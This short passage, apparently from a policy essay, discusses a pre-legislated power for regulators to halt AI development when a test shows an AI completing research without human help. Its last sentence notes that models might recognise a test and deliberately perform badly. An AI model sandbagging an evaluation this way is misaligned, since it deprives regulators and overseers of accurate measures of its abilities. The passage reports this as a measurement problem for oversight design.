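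A power to halt development needs stronger justification, since a mistaken halt could delay useful medicines or give an advantage to a less careful competitor. Legislators could reduce that risk by passing the power in advance and tying it to a specific test result, such as an AI completing a whole research project without human help. The power would then stay unused for many years if the sceptics are right, but the regulator could act at once, without waiting for a new law, if the AI Futures Project is right. Measuring the trigger would be hard, because the regulator would need access to unreleased models and would have to allow for models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly.
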